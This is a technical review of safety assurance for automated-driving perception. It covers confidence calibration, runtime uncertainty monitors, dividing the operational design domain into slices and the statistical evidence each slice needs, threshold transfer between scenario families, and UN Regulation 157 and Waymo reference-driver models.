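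Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared wrappers with conformal prediction. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction does not aim to provide. Combining the two gave the best prediction sets. Fraunhofer IESE reports in *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* that it worked with the automotive engineering firm IAV to apply a wrapper to an existing component.

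### Two places in the safety case

Calibration enters a safety case as evidence gathered before deployment and as part of how the vehicle behaves on the road. The model that predicts whether pedestrians will step out could use both:

- Claim: when the vehicle keeps its speed because the ADS predicts that a pedestrian will wait, the prediction is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time, by day and at night.
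  - Argument: the vehicle keeps its speed only if confidence is at least 0.90, so show that the confidence is right and that the vehicle otherwise slows in time.
    - Sub-claim: the corrected confidence does not exceed accuracy, by day or at night.
      - Evidence: calibration results for each condition, on recordings that engineers did not use for the correction.
    - Sub-claim: the ADS knows which correction to apply.
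      - Evidence: tests of the light sensor at dusk and in tunnels.
    - Sub-claim: below the cut-off, the vehicle slows enough to stop if the pedestrian steps out.
      - Evidence: braking trials.

At night, the learned component reports a confidence of 0.90 but is wrong 28 per cent of the time. Without correction, the vehicle would keep its speed because 0.90 is above the cut-off. Calibration lowers the night value to 0.72, which is below the cut-off, so the vehicle slows. The safety argument can therefore rely on the cut-off only if the calibration evidence is sound.

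Slowing down is one response to low confidence. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a supervisor that replaces an uncertain output with a worst-case value. In its example, a vehicle estimates the grip of the vehicle it is following. The dangerous error is to underestimate it, because the leader could then stop sooner than expected. At 90 km/h, a leader with a friction coefficient of 1.0 can stop in about 32 metres, while one with 0.5 needs 64. A reliable estimate of 0.5 would therefore let the follower drive 32 metres closer. If the uncertainty exceeds a set limit, the supervisor assumes the highest possible grip and the vehicle drops back.

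The limit can also vary with the situation, since the same error does less harm at low speed. Groß and colleagues caution that ISO 26262 forbids developers from dividing situations so finely that each appears harmless. If several uncertain estimates feed into one decision, developers must split the acceptable uncertainty among them.

Other triggers don't depend on the model's confidence. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins suggests rejecting images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, before they reach the detector, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) calculates confidence in an object detector for automated valet parking from the conditions around the vehicle. It uses hazard analysis to find the conditions that matter,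 such as light, fog and rain, and links them to the detector's performance in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. Sensor readings update the expected performance and its variance during the drive.

Triggers based on measured conditions, such as fog, have an important advantage over a cut-off on detection confidence because they can slow the vehicle even when the detector misses a pedestrian. A missed pedestrian has no confidence score, so it can't trigger the cut-off.

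### Why a cut-off can lose its meaning

The meaning of a 0.90 cut-off depends on the conditions, the software and the consequences of each kind of error, so it may change when a developer copies the cut-off into the next programme.

In the day and night example, the uncorrected cut-off accepted every prediction, and 10 per cent were wrong in the first city and 16 per cent in the second. Corrected confidences keep the error within the claimed limit in both cities, but the vehicle then slows for 10 per cent of encounters in the first and 40 per cent in the second. A service that was practical in the first city might be too slow to be useful in the second, or its vehicles might surprise the drivers behind them more often.

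New software can change what a confidence score means, even on the same streets. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8n and DETR had calibration errors of 0.016 and 0.44 on the same clear scenes, so a score of 0.80 from one is not comparable with 0.80 from the other. Retraining a detector will usually change its scores less than switching to a different one, but the developer has to check.

How much worse a miss is than a false alarm determines where the cut-off should be. Suppose a developer accepts λ false alarms to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that is real with probability p produces 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it produces p misses, which are as bad as λp false alarms. Taylor and colleagues show that the vehicle should then keep the box if p is at least 1 / (1 + λ). The developer of a slow shuttle, for which a needless stop is mostly a nuisance, might accept 99 false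 alarms to avoid one miss and use a cut-off of 0.01. On a motorway, where hard braking is itself dangerous, 9 false alarms and a cut-off of 0.10 may be more sensible.

This rule carries over between programmes, but it gives the right result only if p is calibrated in the new conditions. Taylor and colleagues estimated p with a model fitted on a large American driving data set, where its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. They then tried it on a separate collection of bad-weather images. The cut-off was 9.1 per cent, which corresponds to accepting ten false alarms to avoid one miss. In fog, 17 per cent of the boxes near the cut-off were real, so the detector was dropping boxes when keeping them would have added only about five false alarms for each miss avoided. The developer can therefore reuse the rule, but has to check the probabilities with labelled data from the new programme.

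### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration alone does not show whether a detector's confidence is reliable on the inputs that matter most. Calibration data contain only what somebody collected, and a detector may assign 0.95 confidence to a wrong answer about an overturned lorry or a person in a carnival costume. Because such cases are rare, a few confident mistakes hardly change the calibration error, and nobody can correct them without examples.

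The usual reply is that a monitor can detect something unfamiliar and slow the vehicle or trigger a fallback. The methods above include several such monitors: the GPS check in an uncertainty wrapper, the rejection of poor images, and the familiarity measure of Beemelmanns and colleagues. In Singapore, that measure cut the error remaining after isotonic regression by almost a third, without labelled data from the city.

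Showing that a monitor works is harder. Normal inputs are difficult to define, and Burton and Herd note that unfamiliar ones are too rare to provide much test data. It is also difficult to tell whether unfamiliar input caused a detector to fail. They recommend dedicated tests, including some with synthetic images, but these cover only the kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody anticipated. Even familiar conditions can be hard to recognise from images. The camera-only weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried failed to identify fog reliably.

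The reply is therefore convincing for conditions that a separate instrument can measure. A rain sensor, a clock and a GPS receiver don't share the detector's blind spots, and engineers can test them with ordinary methods. The reply is much weaker for a strange object on a familiar street on a clear day, when all these instruments give normal readings. The familiarity measure may lower the confidence of a wrong box, but it can't add a box that the detector never produced. When the detector misses an object, the vehicle needs another way to find it, such as a radar or lidar channel that detects anything solid in its path and rarely misses the same objects as the camera.

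## How is the operational design domain divided, and how much evidence does each slice need?

A single failure rate for the whole operational design domain (ODD) can hide a dangerously high rate in one slice, just as a pooled calibration error can hide overconfidence at night. Engineers therefore measure performance separately in each slice. They have to decide how to divide the ODD, and the more slices they create, the less data they have for each.

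### From taxonomy to slices

Engineers describe an ODD with a taxonomy, a tree of attributes and their permitted values. ISO 34503 and the British specification BSI PAS 1883 both start from scenery (such as junctions and lanes), environmental conditions (such as rain and fog) and moving road users. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO taxonomy into a template that software can read. In its example, the software rejects any lane width outside the range of 2.7 to 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever fills in the template has to choose left or right.

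Taxonomies can get very large. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) extended part of the ISO taxonomy to 232 concepts, including 55 road markings and 96 elements of scenery, without counting pedestrians or vehicles. A person or a program has to recognise such concepts in a recording before engineers can assign it to a slice. Ünal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose vision-language models can do this without special training. Their own test set has ten images per concept, mostly taken in daylight. Each image has only one label, so the test measures how often a model finds the labelled concept but not how often it reports one that isn't there.

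The simplest way to define slices is to choose the attributes in advance. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) used a language model to list conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect, and kept six that simple software could tag: night, people close to vehicles, small or distant people, blur, glare and crowds. It excluded pedestrian crossings because the software could not recognise them reliably. It then weighted each slice by risk, scored 1,000 frames from a driving data set and selected the 200 with the highest scores. Of these, 98.5 per cent belonged to a risk slice and contained at least one pedestrian the detector missed, compared with 34.0 per cent of 200 random frames.

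Much of that gain follows from the definition. A frame counts only if it belongs to a risk slice, and 634 of the 1,000 frames belong to none, so a random sample is unlikely to score much above 37 per cent. The selection method also could not make up for gaps in the data, which included only two frames showing night and three showing glare. Hüger's rule is to report the result but state which slices have too little data. For a safety case, this rule is probably more useful than the selection method, because it stops a developer from citing the result as evidence about night driving.

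### Searching for weak groups

Slices chosen in advance reflect what engineers already worry about. Slice discovery instead searches the test results for groups in which the model does badly. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, did this for pedestrians in three steps:

1. They cut every pedestrian out of the images and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to label attributes such as age, skin colour and clothing colour.
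2. They recorded whether the model under test had recognised each pedestrian correctly.
3. A search algorithm tried every attribute and every pair of attributes, and ranked the resulting groups by error rate and size.

The search for weak slices excluded the smallest pedestrians, because size would otherwise have dominated it. For a detector tested on BDD100k, a large driving data set, the worst of the five top-ranked slices contained 14 per cent of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 22 per cent, compared with an average of about 6 per cent. For a model tested on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the worst slice contained 9 per cent of the pedestrians and had an error rate of 10.5 per cent, seven times the average. Descriptions of the weak slices in both data sets repeatedly included occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour.

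Wrong labels make weak slices look better than they are. Suppose a program's "night" label is right 80 per cent of the time and its "day" label 95 per cent. The detector misses 8 per cent of the pedestrians labelled "night" and 2 per cent of those labelled "day". The true miss rate at night is then

(0.08 × 0.95 − 0.02 × 0.20) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.096,

or 9.6 per cent, because daytime pedestrians with the wrong label had lowered the measured rate. Gannamaneni and colleagues apply this correction after checking 60 samples of each attribute by hand. It assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's errors, and their experiments indicate that this isn't always so. A blurred image, for example, can confuse both.

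The search finds only weaknesses that the chosen attributes can describe. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) widens the search by having a language model propose conditions in ordinary words, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the condition counts as a weakness if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. On a benchmark of about 12,000 images, 3,769 of them from the KITTI driving data set, the ten highest-ranked results had a precision of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. More than a quarter of these results were wrong, so an engineer still has to check them.

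Even with perfect labels, a search through many slices finds some that look weak by chance. Nine attributes with two values each give 162 slices of one or two attributes. If a detector performed equally well in all of them, and engineers flagged every slice whose result had only a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance, they would flag about eight. Engineers should therefore treat a weakness found by searching as a hypothesis and test it on data not used in the search.

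### Two thousand encounters, many times over

Suppose a developer describes pedestrian encounters by weather, light, road type, traffic density, speed and how much of the pedestrian is visible. With four values for each attribute, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 slices.

For pedestrians who step into the vehicle's path, the earlier limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³ failures per encounter took about 2,000 independent, failure-free encounters to demonstrate with 95 per cent confidence. If the developer tests k slices separately and wants no more than a 5 per cent chance that any bad slice passes, the usual correction divides the 5 per cent by k:

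n ≥ ln(0.05 / k) / ln(1 − p).

| Slices | Failure-free encounters in each | Total encounters | Distance at one encounter per 1,000 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2 million km |
| 20 | 4,000 | 80,000 | 80 million km |
| 4,096 | 7,500 | 31 million | 31 billion km |

The correction only doubles the number of encounters needed per slice for 20 slices, and not quite quadruples it for 4,096. Most of the extra evidence is needed because each slice starts from zero. The distances assume that encounters are spread evenly across the slices. If rainy nights account for 1 per cent of encounters, collecting 4,000 rainy-night encounters on ordinary drives takes 400 million kilometres.

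The developer needs the correction if they test 20 slices and then drive in whichever ones pass, because without it the chance that at least one of 20 bad slices passes is up to 64 per cent. If they release the vehicle only when all 20 slices pass, 2,000 encounters in each are enough without the correction, because a vehicle with even one bad slice has at most a 5 per cent chance of release. This guarantee weakens if the developer repeats failed tests until they pass.

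A vehicle ten times better than the limit would still fail 12 times on average over 80,000 encounters. It would have to be about 170 times better to have a 50% chance of no failures.

A realistic test therefore has to allow some failures, which means it needs more data. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for the number of test cases needed when the true failure rate is expected to be half the limit. With a 5 per cent chance of rejecting such a system and a 5 per cent chance of accepting one whose failure rate is at the limit, the formula gives about 21,000 encounters per slice, or 420,000 for 20 slices, before any correction.

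### Ways to need less evidence

Combining 20 slices into five reduces the total number of failure-free encounters needed from 80,000 to about 15,000. Under Wiesbrock's criterion, engineers should keep dividing the ODD until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a slice. They can therefore merge two slices if they have good reason to expect the same failure rate in both, as they might for dry streets in May and September. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone can apply the criterion systematically with realistic resources.

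Merging slices that should stay separate hides the problem they are meant to reveal. In Wiesbrock's example, a train may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track (10⁻⁸). It misses light-skinned people at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and dark-skinned people at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the train passes, although dark-skinned people are 200 times as likely to be missed. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group. The weak slices that Gannamaneni and colleagues found suggest this is a practical concern for pedestrian detectors too.

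**Sharing data through a statistical model.** Engineers can estimate how much each condition changes the odds of failure instead of merging slices. For six attributes with four values each, such a model needs 19 numbers (a baseline and three for each attribute) instead of 4,096 separate rates. If rain doubles the odds and night triples them, the model predicts six times the odds on a rainy night, even with very few recordings of rainy nights. This prediction is too low if rain and darkness together raise the odds more than sixfold, for instance because headlights reflect off the wet road. Engineers can add a number for this combination, but then they need enough recordings of rainy nights to estimate it.

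A hierarchical model assumes that the failure rates of all slices come from a common distribution, and moves the estimate for a slice with little data towards the average. This is reasonable when there is no reason to expect that slice to differ from the others. But if a rarely tested slice is more dangerous than the others, the model makes it look safer than it is.

Combinatorial testing uses a small set of tests to include every pair of attribute values at least once. For six attributes with four values each, about 20 well-chosen tests can cover all 240 pairs. This works well for ordinary software, in which a fault often needs only one or two conditions and then appears every time. A learned detector may fail in 1 of 500 similar encounters, and a single test will usually miss that. Wiesbrock mainly objects that combinatorial tests ignore how often each combination occurs, so the share of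 tests passed does not estimate the failure rate on the road. Because so few tests are needed, they are still useful for finding gross faults before the expensive testing starts.

**Starting with a very narrow ODD.** Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, divided a simulated locomotive's route through a Munich shunting yard into four "micro-ODDs", each a short section of track in clear weather around midday. They placed cubes on or beside the track, with edges of up to 3 metres in steps of half a metre. In 56 runs, they found that:

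- the software detected small cubes but missed the largest ones, which were about the size of a freight wagon;
- it sometimes stopped for cubes on the neighbouring track, because its map described 1.5 kilometres of track with only 27 points;
- with nothing in the way, the locomotive drove past its destination, because nobody had implemented a function to stop there.

With so few conditions, the engineers could trace each failure to a cause. But 56 runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if all had succeeded, they would have shown only that the rate was below about 5 per cent in that yard in good weather. A developer who later combines many micro-ODDs into a useful service needs evidence for each one and for the transitions between them.

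**Modelling how often conditions occur.** Wiesbrock adds probabilities to the ODD taxonomy. Engineers state how common each attribute value is and how attributes depend on one another (summer days are warmer, for example), and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. They draw test cases at random from this model. 2,000 failure-free encounters are enough to check the overall failure rate, however many slices the taxonomy has. But a slice that makes up 1 per cent of encounters contributes only about 20 of them, so a claim about that slice needs its own test. The method also assumes that the probabilities are right. Wiesbrock demonstrates it by modelling the surroundings of an automatic train, including track, signals and weather, and reports that in earlier experiments even rough models worked significantly better than combinatorial selection.

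**Deriving the ODD from recordings.** Many of the 4,096 combinations may never occur, such as snow in a tropical city. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) defines the ODD as the region around conditions that the system has recorded. Each recorded condition gives a new condition a score, which is lower the further apart the two are. The new condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score is high enough.

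Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but not on driving. More than 99 per cent of the flight conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. With a threshold calibrated to exclude a tenth of conditions like the recorded ones, it accepted only 59 per cent of the conditions inside the ODD for one part and 46 per cent for the other, because the recordings did not cover the rest. Rejecting conditions that the recordings don't cover suits a safety case, but Christensen and colleagues stress that the method shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. An ODD defined this way would include a dangerous junction if the vehicle passed it every day.

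Christensen and colleagues also define when two ODDs are similar, but their definition doesn't include how often conditions occur or how much harm they can cause. Similarity under this definition is therefore not enough to justify merging two slices.

### Does the test set match the streets?

An overall failure rate is meaningful only if the test set contains conditions in roughly the same proportions as the TOD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure the mismatch with the total variation distance,

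D = ½ Σ |πₖ − θₖ|,

where πₖ is the share of category k in the test set and θₖ its share in the TOD. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no category in common.

The distance limits how far the measured failure rate can be from the rate on the road. In the earlier example, rainy nights made up 5 per cent of the test data but 30 per cent of encounters in the city, so the distance is 0.25. The detector's miss rate was 9 percentage points higher on rainy nights than in ordinary conditions. Multiplying the two gives 2.25 points, which is exactly the difference between the measured miss rate and the rate in the city. With more than two categories, this product is the largest possible error.

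Nobody knows the shares in the TOD exactly, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine a prior estimate, such as one from experts or traffic surveys, with observed counts. They vary the weight given to the prior estimate and report the distance as an interval. A wide interval means the developer needs more data about the TOD.

Their numerical example uses 1,600 artificial scenarios in 32 categories. The test set deliberately contains too much bad weather, night and city driving, yet the calculated distance is only 0.0011 to 0.0045, which looks like an excellent match. This is probably because the observed counts come from the test set itself, so the method largely compares the test set with itself. The prior estimate has the weight of only 5 to 20 observations against 1,600, so even a test set that had no category in common with it would be at a distance of at most 0.012. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou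 and colleagues acknowledge that the two distributions often come from the same limited data, and leave the problem to future work. Until it is solved, a developer should estimate the TOD from separate sources, such as traffic counts and weather records.

A small distance can still leave a dangerous slice untested. If a test set omits a condition that makes up 0.5 per cent of encounters, the distance may be only 0.005. But if the vehicle always fails in that condition, those failures alone give an overall failure rate of 5 × 10⁻³, more than three times the limit in the pedestrian example.

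A developer may also want a test set with a larger share of rainy nights than the TOD, so that this slice has enough data. They can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each slice's result by its share in the TOD. Wiesbrock proposes the same weighting for old test results. It works only if the tests include every condition that occurs with more than negligible frequency. Engineers also have to recalculate the statistical confidence, because a few tests in a common slice may now carry most of the weight.

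### What no slice covers

All of these methods depend on a list of attributes or on recordings. Steam from a manhole may appear in neither, but the vehicle will still encounter it. If this happens on a dry city street at noon, the encounter counts towards the slice for dry streets in daylight, which the developer may consider the safest.

Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive operational design domain (ODD), which includes only the conditions it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything it doesn't exclude. These definitions offer little help, because a vehicle may not recognise when it has left its ODD. For example, a restrictive ODD that doesn't list steam excludes it, but a vehicle that can't recognise steam will keep driving.

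Schäfer and Cichon use cubes to represent obstacles instead of listing every kind. They suggest that because the locomotive only has to detect that something is on the track, not identify it, developers could avoid having to prove that a list of obstacles is complete, which is impossible. This argument is good for solid objects on a railway track but weaker on a road, where a cable at windscreen height looks nothing like a cube and the vehicle often has to predict what a person will do next.

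Developers can estimate how often the vehicle will meet something new, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The probability that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters so far. If 40 kinds of obstacle have appeared exactly once in 80,000 encounters, about one future encounter in 2,000 will involve an unseen kind. If the vehicle mishandled all of these, they would use up a third of the permitted failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻³. The estimate applies only to the place where the developer collected the data, and it is too low if the recordings contain strange objects that neither the detector nor the people labelling the images noticed.

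## Can a threshold set for one scenario family be used for another?

The limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³ failures per encounter is based on two assumptions about a single scenario family: a pedestrian steps into the vehicle's path once every 1,000 kilometres, and one failure in 50 causes a serious injury. A developer who needs a limit for a similar family could save work by copying the number, since the same detector and brakes have to handle both.

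### Pedestrians behind parked cars

Suppose the existing limit covers only pedestrians whom the vehicle can see before they step out. Others step out from behind parked cars, and the vehicle meets one of these hidden pedestrians every 500 kilometres (E = 0.002). A failure seriously injures the pedestrian in three cases out of ten (h = 0.3), because the vehicle is already close and the pedestrian has little time to jump clear. If the developer gives this family the same share of the risk budget, 3 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per kilometre, the allowed failure probability is

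f = 3 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.002 × 0.3) = 5 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 20,000 encounters. This is thirty times stricter than the limit for visible pedestrians. Exposure accounts for a factor of 2 and harm for a factor of 15.

Under the copied limit, a vehicle could pass its test and still cause 0.002 × 1.5 × 10⁻³ × 0.3 = 9 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per kilometre among hidden pedestrians, which is nine times the budget for all scenario families together.

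Applying the stricter threshold to encounters with visible pedestrians is safe but requires much more testing. To show that the vehicle fails in fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁵ of these encounters, the developer would need about 60,000 failure-free encounters instead of 2,000. At one encounter per 1,000 kilometres, that means 60 million kilometres of driving.

The developer can also bring the two limits closer together by changing the shares. Demonstrating a limit f takes about 3 / f encounters, or 3 / (f · E) kilometres. For a family with share s of the budget, the distance equals 3h / s, which doesn't depend on exposure. With equal shares, visible pedestrians require 2 million kilometres and hidden ones 30 million. If the developer raises the share for hidden pedestrians to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ and leaves 0.4 × 10⁻⁸ for visible ones, both require about 16 million kilometres, and the same test drives can serve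 for both. The limits are then roughly 9 × 10⁻⁵ and 19 × 10⁻⁵. The total risk stays the same, but the limit for visible pedestrians becomes eight times stricter, and the developer has to justify the new shares in the safety case.

### Two driver models in a UN regulation

Regulators faced a similar problem when they extended UN Regulation No. 157 to higher speeds. The regulation covers automated lane keeping on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists, such as motorways. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but in June 2022 the UN's vehicle forum adopted an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

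The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) requires that the system not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex offers two reference-driver models as guidance, and a collision counts as preventable if the modelled driver avoids it. The scenarios fall into three families: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle (a cut-out), or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

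One of the models, here called the threshold model, handles a cut-in as follows:

1. It notices the cut-in when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is less than 2 seconds. This is the gap divided by the closing speed.
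4. Its braking reaches 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², within 0.6 seconds.

For the other families, the model keeps the same reaction times but uses a different sign of danger. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the reaction starts once that vehicle's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². For a cut-out, the limit is again 2 seconds, but of time headway (the gap divided by the vehicle's own speed) rather than time to collision. A vehicle at 100 km/h, 56 metres behind a car at 90 km/h, has a headway of 2 seconds but a time to collision of 20 seconds. A developer who copied "2 seconds" from one family to another without its definition would have a very different requirement.

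The other model, called the fuzzy safety model, represents a driver who brakes gently before a situation becomes an emergency. For a vehicle at speed u behind one at speed w, in metres per second, it calculates two distances in metres:

d(safe) = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 4) − w² / (2 × 7) + 2

d(unsafe) = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 6) − w² / (2 × 7)

The safe and unsafe distances both assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at 7 m/s² and that the driver reacts after 0.75 seconds. At the safe distance, the driver can stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and still have 2 metres to spare. At the unsafe distance, the driver needs the maximum braking of 6 m/s² to stop in time. As the gap shrinks from roughly the safe distance to the unsafe distance, the model's braking increases from zero to 4 m/s². A separate calculation raises it to as much as 6 m/s² when a collision is close.

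The models can respond very differently to the same event. Suppose a car travelling at 80 km/h cuts in 60 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h. The gap is between the unsafe distance of 50 metres and the safe distance of 84 metres, so the fuzzy model brakes at about 3 m/s². The threshold model does not brake, because the time to collision is almost 11 seconds.

The fuzzy model came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). In 2020, Ciuffo presented the JRC's concerns about the Japanese approach behind the threshold model, including its lack of proper validation and limited scalability.

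*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a JRC study, compared four models. Two came from the original regulation, and the third was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules proposed by industry. All three either brake fully or do nothing. The fourth, the fuzzy model, brakes early, which greatly reduced the number of collisions classed as unpreventable. It also classified real traffic data best, and regulators added it to the amendment. However, the JRC was testing its own model, so an independent check was needed.

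### What two seconds means at higher speeds

The amended regulation doesn't extend every low-speed number to 130 km/h. The table of minimum following distances stops at 60 km/h, and national rules apply above that. The system must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, but at higher speeds it need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. The driver models have one set of parameters for all speeds, although the annex's example simulations stop at 60 km/h.

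The threshold model starts braking 2 seconds before a collision would occur, which is early enough at closing speeds up to about 93 km/h. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h can't exceed that limit when it approaches a car moving in the same direction, because the closing speed is at most 60 km/h. But a vehicle at 130 km/h may meet a car that pulls out of a queue at 20 km/h, which gives a closing speed of 110 km/h. The model then starts to brake 61 metres away but needs about 71 metres, so it crashes. Keeping the 2-second threshold at the higher speed makes the requirement more lenient, because engineers who relied on the model would class this collision as unpreventable, although a driver who braked one second earlier would have avoided it.

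Another rule in the regulation adjusts for closing speed. It has the same form as the EU's cut-in test but allows 0.1 seconds more for the response. Its time-to-collision limit is 0.8 seconds at a closing speed of 20 km/h, 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h and 2.9 seconds at 110 km/h. If the slow car enters the lane 3 seconds before the collision, this rule requires the system to avoid a crash that is unpreventable under the threshold model.

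Time to collision is one of several criticality metrics, which measure how close a situation is to a crash. Each works well only in some situations. If one vehicle follows 5 metres behind another and both are travelling at 100 km/h, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. But the headway is 0.18 seconds, which leaves the following driver or system no time to react if the vehicle ahead brakes.

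Geometry also matters. Suppose a vehicle is 2 seconds from a crossing and a pedestrian is walking towards its path at 1.5 metres per second. The two will meet if the pedestrian has 3 metres to go, but if the pedestrian has 8 metres to go, the vehicle will pass first. A cut-off based only on the vehicle's arrival time can't distinguish these cases, so engineers have to compare both arrival times.

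Similar metrics can use different reference points. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) defines gap time as the time until the vehicle's front bumper reaches the line of the leader's rear bumper, while time headway uses a different line on the leader. If that line is at the leader's front bumper, time headway behind a 16-metre lorry at 72 km/h is 0.8 seconds longer than gap time.

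The right cut-off also depends on the type of vehicle. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires a following gap of 1.6 seconds for cars and 2.4 seconds for buses and heavy trucks. Waymo (2020) argues that safe-distance formulas in general would require developers to agree on suitable values for a wide range of traffic scenarios, which gets harder as the ODD becomes more complex.

### A test on real near-crashes

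In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both UN models on 38 cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. They reconstructed the other vehicle's movements from video and replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

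The threshold model crashed in three of those 24. It braked in 34 events, later than the human driver in 27 of them, with a median delay of half a second. In all three crashes, the other vehicle moved sideways relatively fast. A human driver can react sooner to a sudden swerve, but the model always brakes a fixed reaction time after the other vehicle has moved a fixed distance sideways.

The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds earlier, and once it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. It brakes early because its check for sideways movement compares the time the other vehicle needs to reach its own path with the time it needs to pass that vehicle. In the earlier example, with a gap of 60 metres and a closing speed of 20 km/h, passing takes about 12 seconds.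 A car 1.5 metres to the side would therefore trigger braking if it drifted towards the model's path at only 12 centimetres per second, which many drivers do without meaning to change lanes.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as handling a critical situation well. By that definition, the threshold model isn't careful enough and the fuzzy model may be too careful. For approval, the threshold model's error is more worrying because it can excuse an ADS for a crash that ordinary drivers avoided. The fuzzy model can set a stricter requirement than a careful human could meet, which may be unfair to manufacturers but doesn't lower the standard of safety.

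Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and the original study found most near-crashes by looking for hard braking or swerving, so it may have missed drivers who slowed down early. Olleja and colleagues think the drivers were probably no more careful than average. If so, a careful model should have reacted earlier than these drivers did, which makes the threshold model look worse and some of the fuzzy model's early braking look reasonable.

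The results also apply only to cut-ins, so they don't show how well either model represents a driver when the vehicle ahead brakes or changes lane. The JRC had validated the models on everyday motorway traffic, where emergencies are rare, and a model that does well there can still fail in a near-crash. Researchers still use the fuzzy model with its original values. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, adopts the regulation's reaction time, braking limits and standstill distance.

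### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a reference driver across many more scenario families. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tested its software before starting driverless services in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light. Separate methods cover sensor failures and other faults in the ADS itself.

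The reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is never drunk or tired and always watches the danger, which no human driver manages all the time. Its response time is

T = a + b · r,

where r is the time over which the surprising event unfolds. Researchers fitted the line to data on people who had their eyes on the road. The more suddenly something happens, the faster NIEON responds, whereas the UN threshold model has a fixed delay.

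Waymo uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so NIEON responds faster and is harder to match. Kusano and colleagues justify this by citing the service's dense urban setting and the risk of severe injury to people outside a vehicle. They don't give the values, but suppose *a* is 0.6 seconds for vehicles and 0.4 for pedestrians, with *b* = 0.5. If an event takes one second to unfold, NIEON responds to a vehicle after 1.1 seconds and to a pedestrian after 0.9. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 3 metres in the extra 0.2 seconds.

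Once the NIEON model responds to a conflict, it can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and the engineers count whichever gives the best outcome. A human driver would have to choose without knowing the outcomes. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84 per cent of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to the conflict. This supports using it as a demanding benchmark, but doesn't show that it is equally realistic in every scenario family.

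### Why Waymo doesn't use one pooled score

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 safety groups by type of conflict and by the other road user involved. One group, for example, contains vehicles that cut across the ADS's path from the side, whether turning left, turning right or driving straight on. Two broad groups also cover conflicts with vehicles and conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, respectively. In every group, the ADS must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON.

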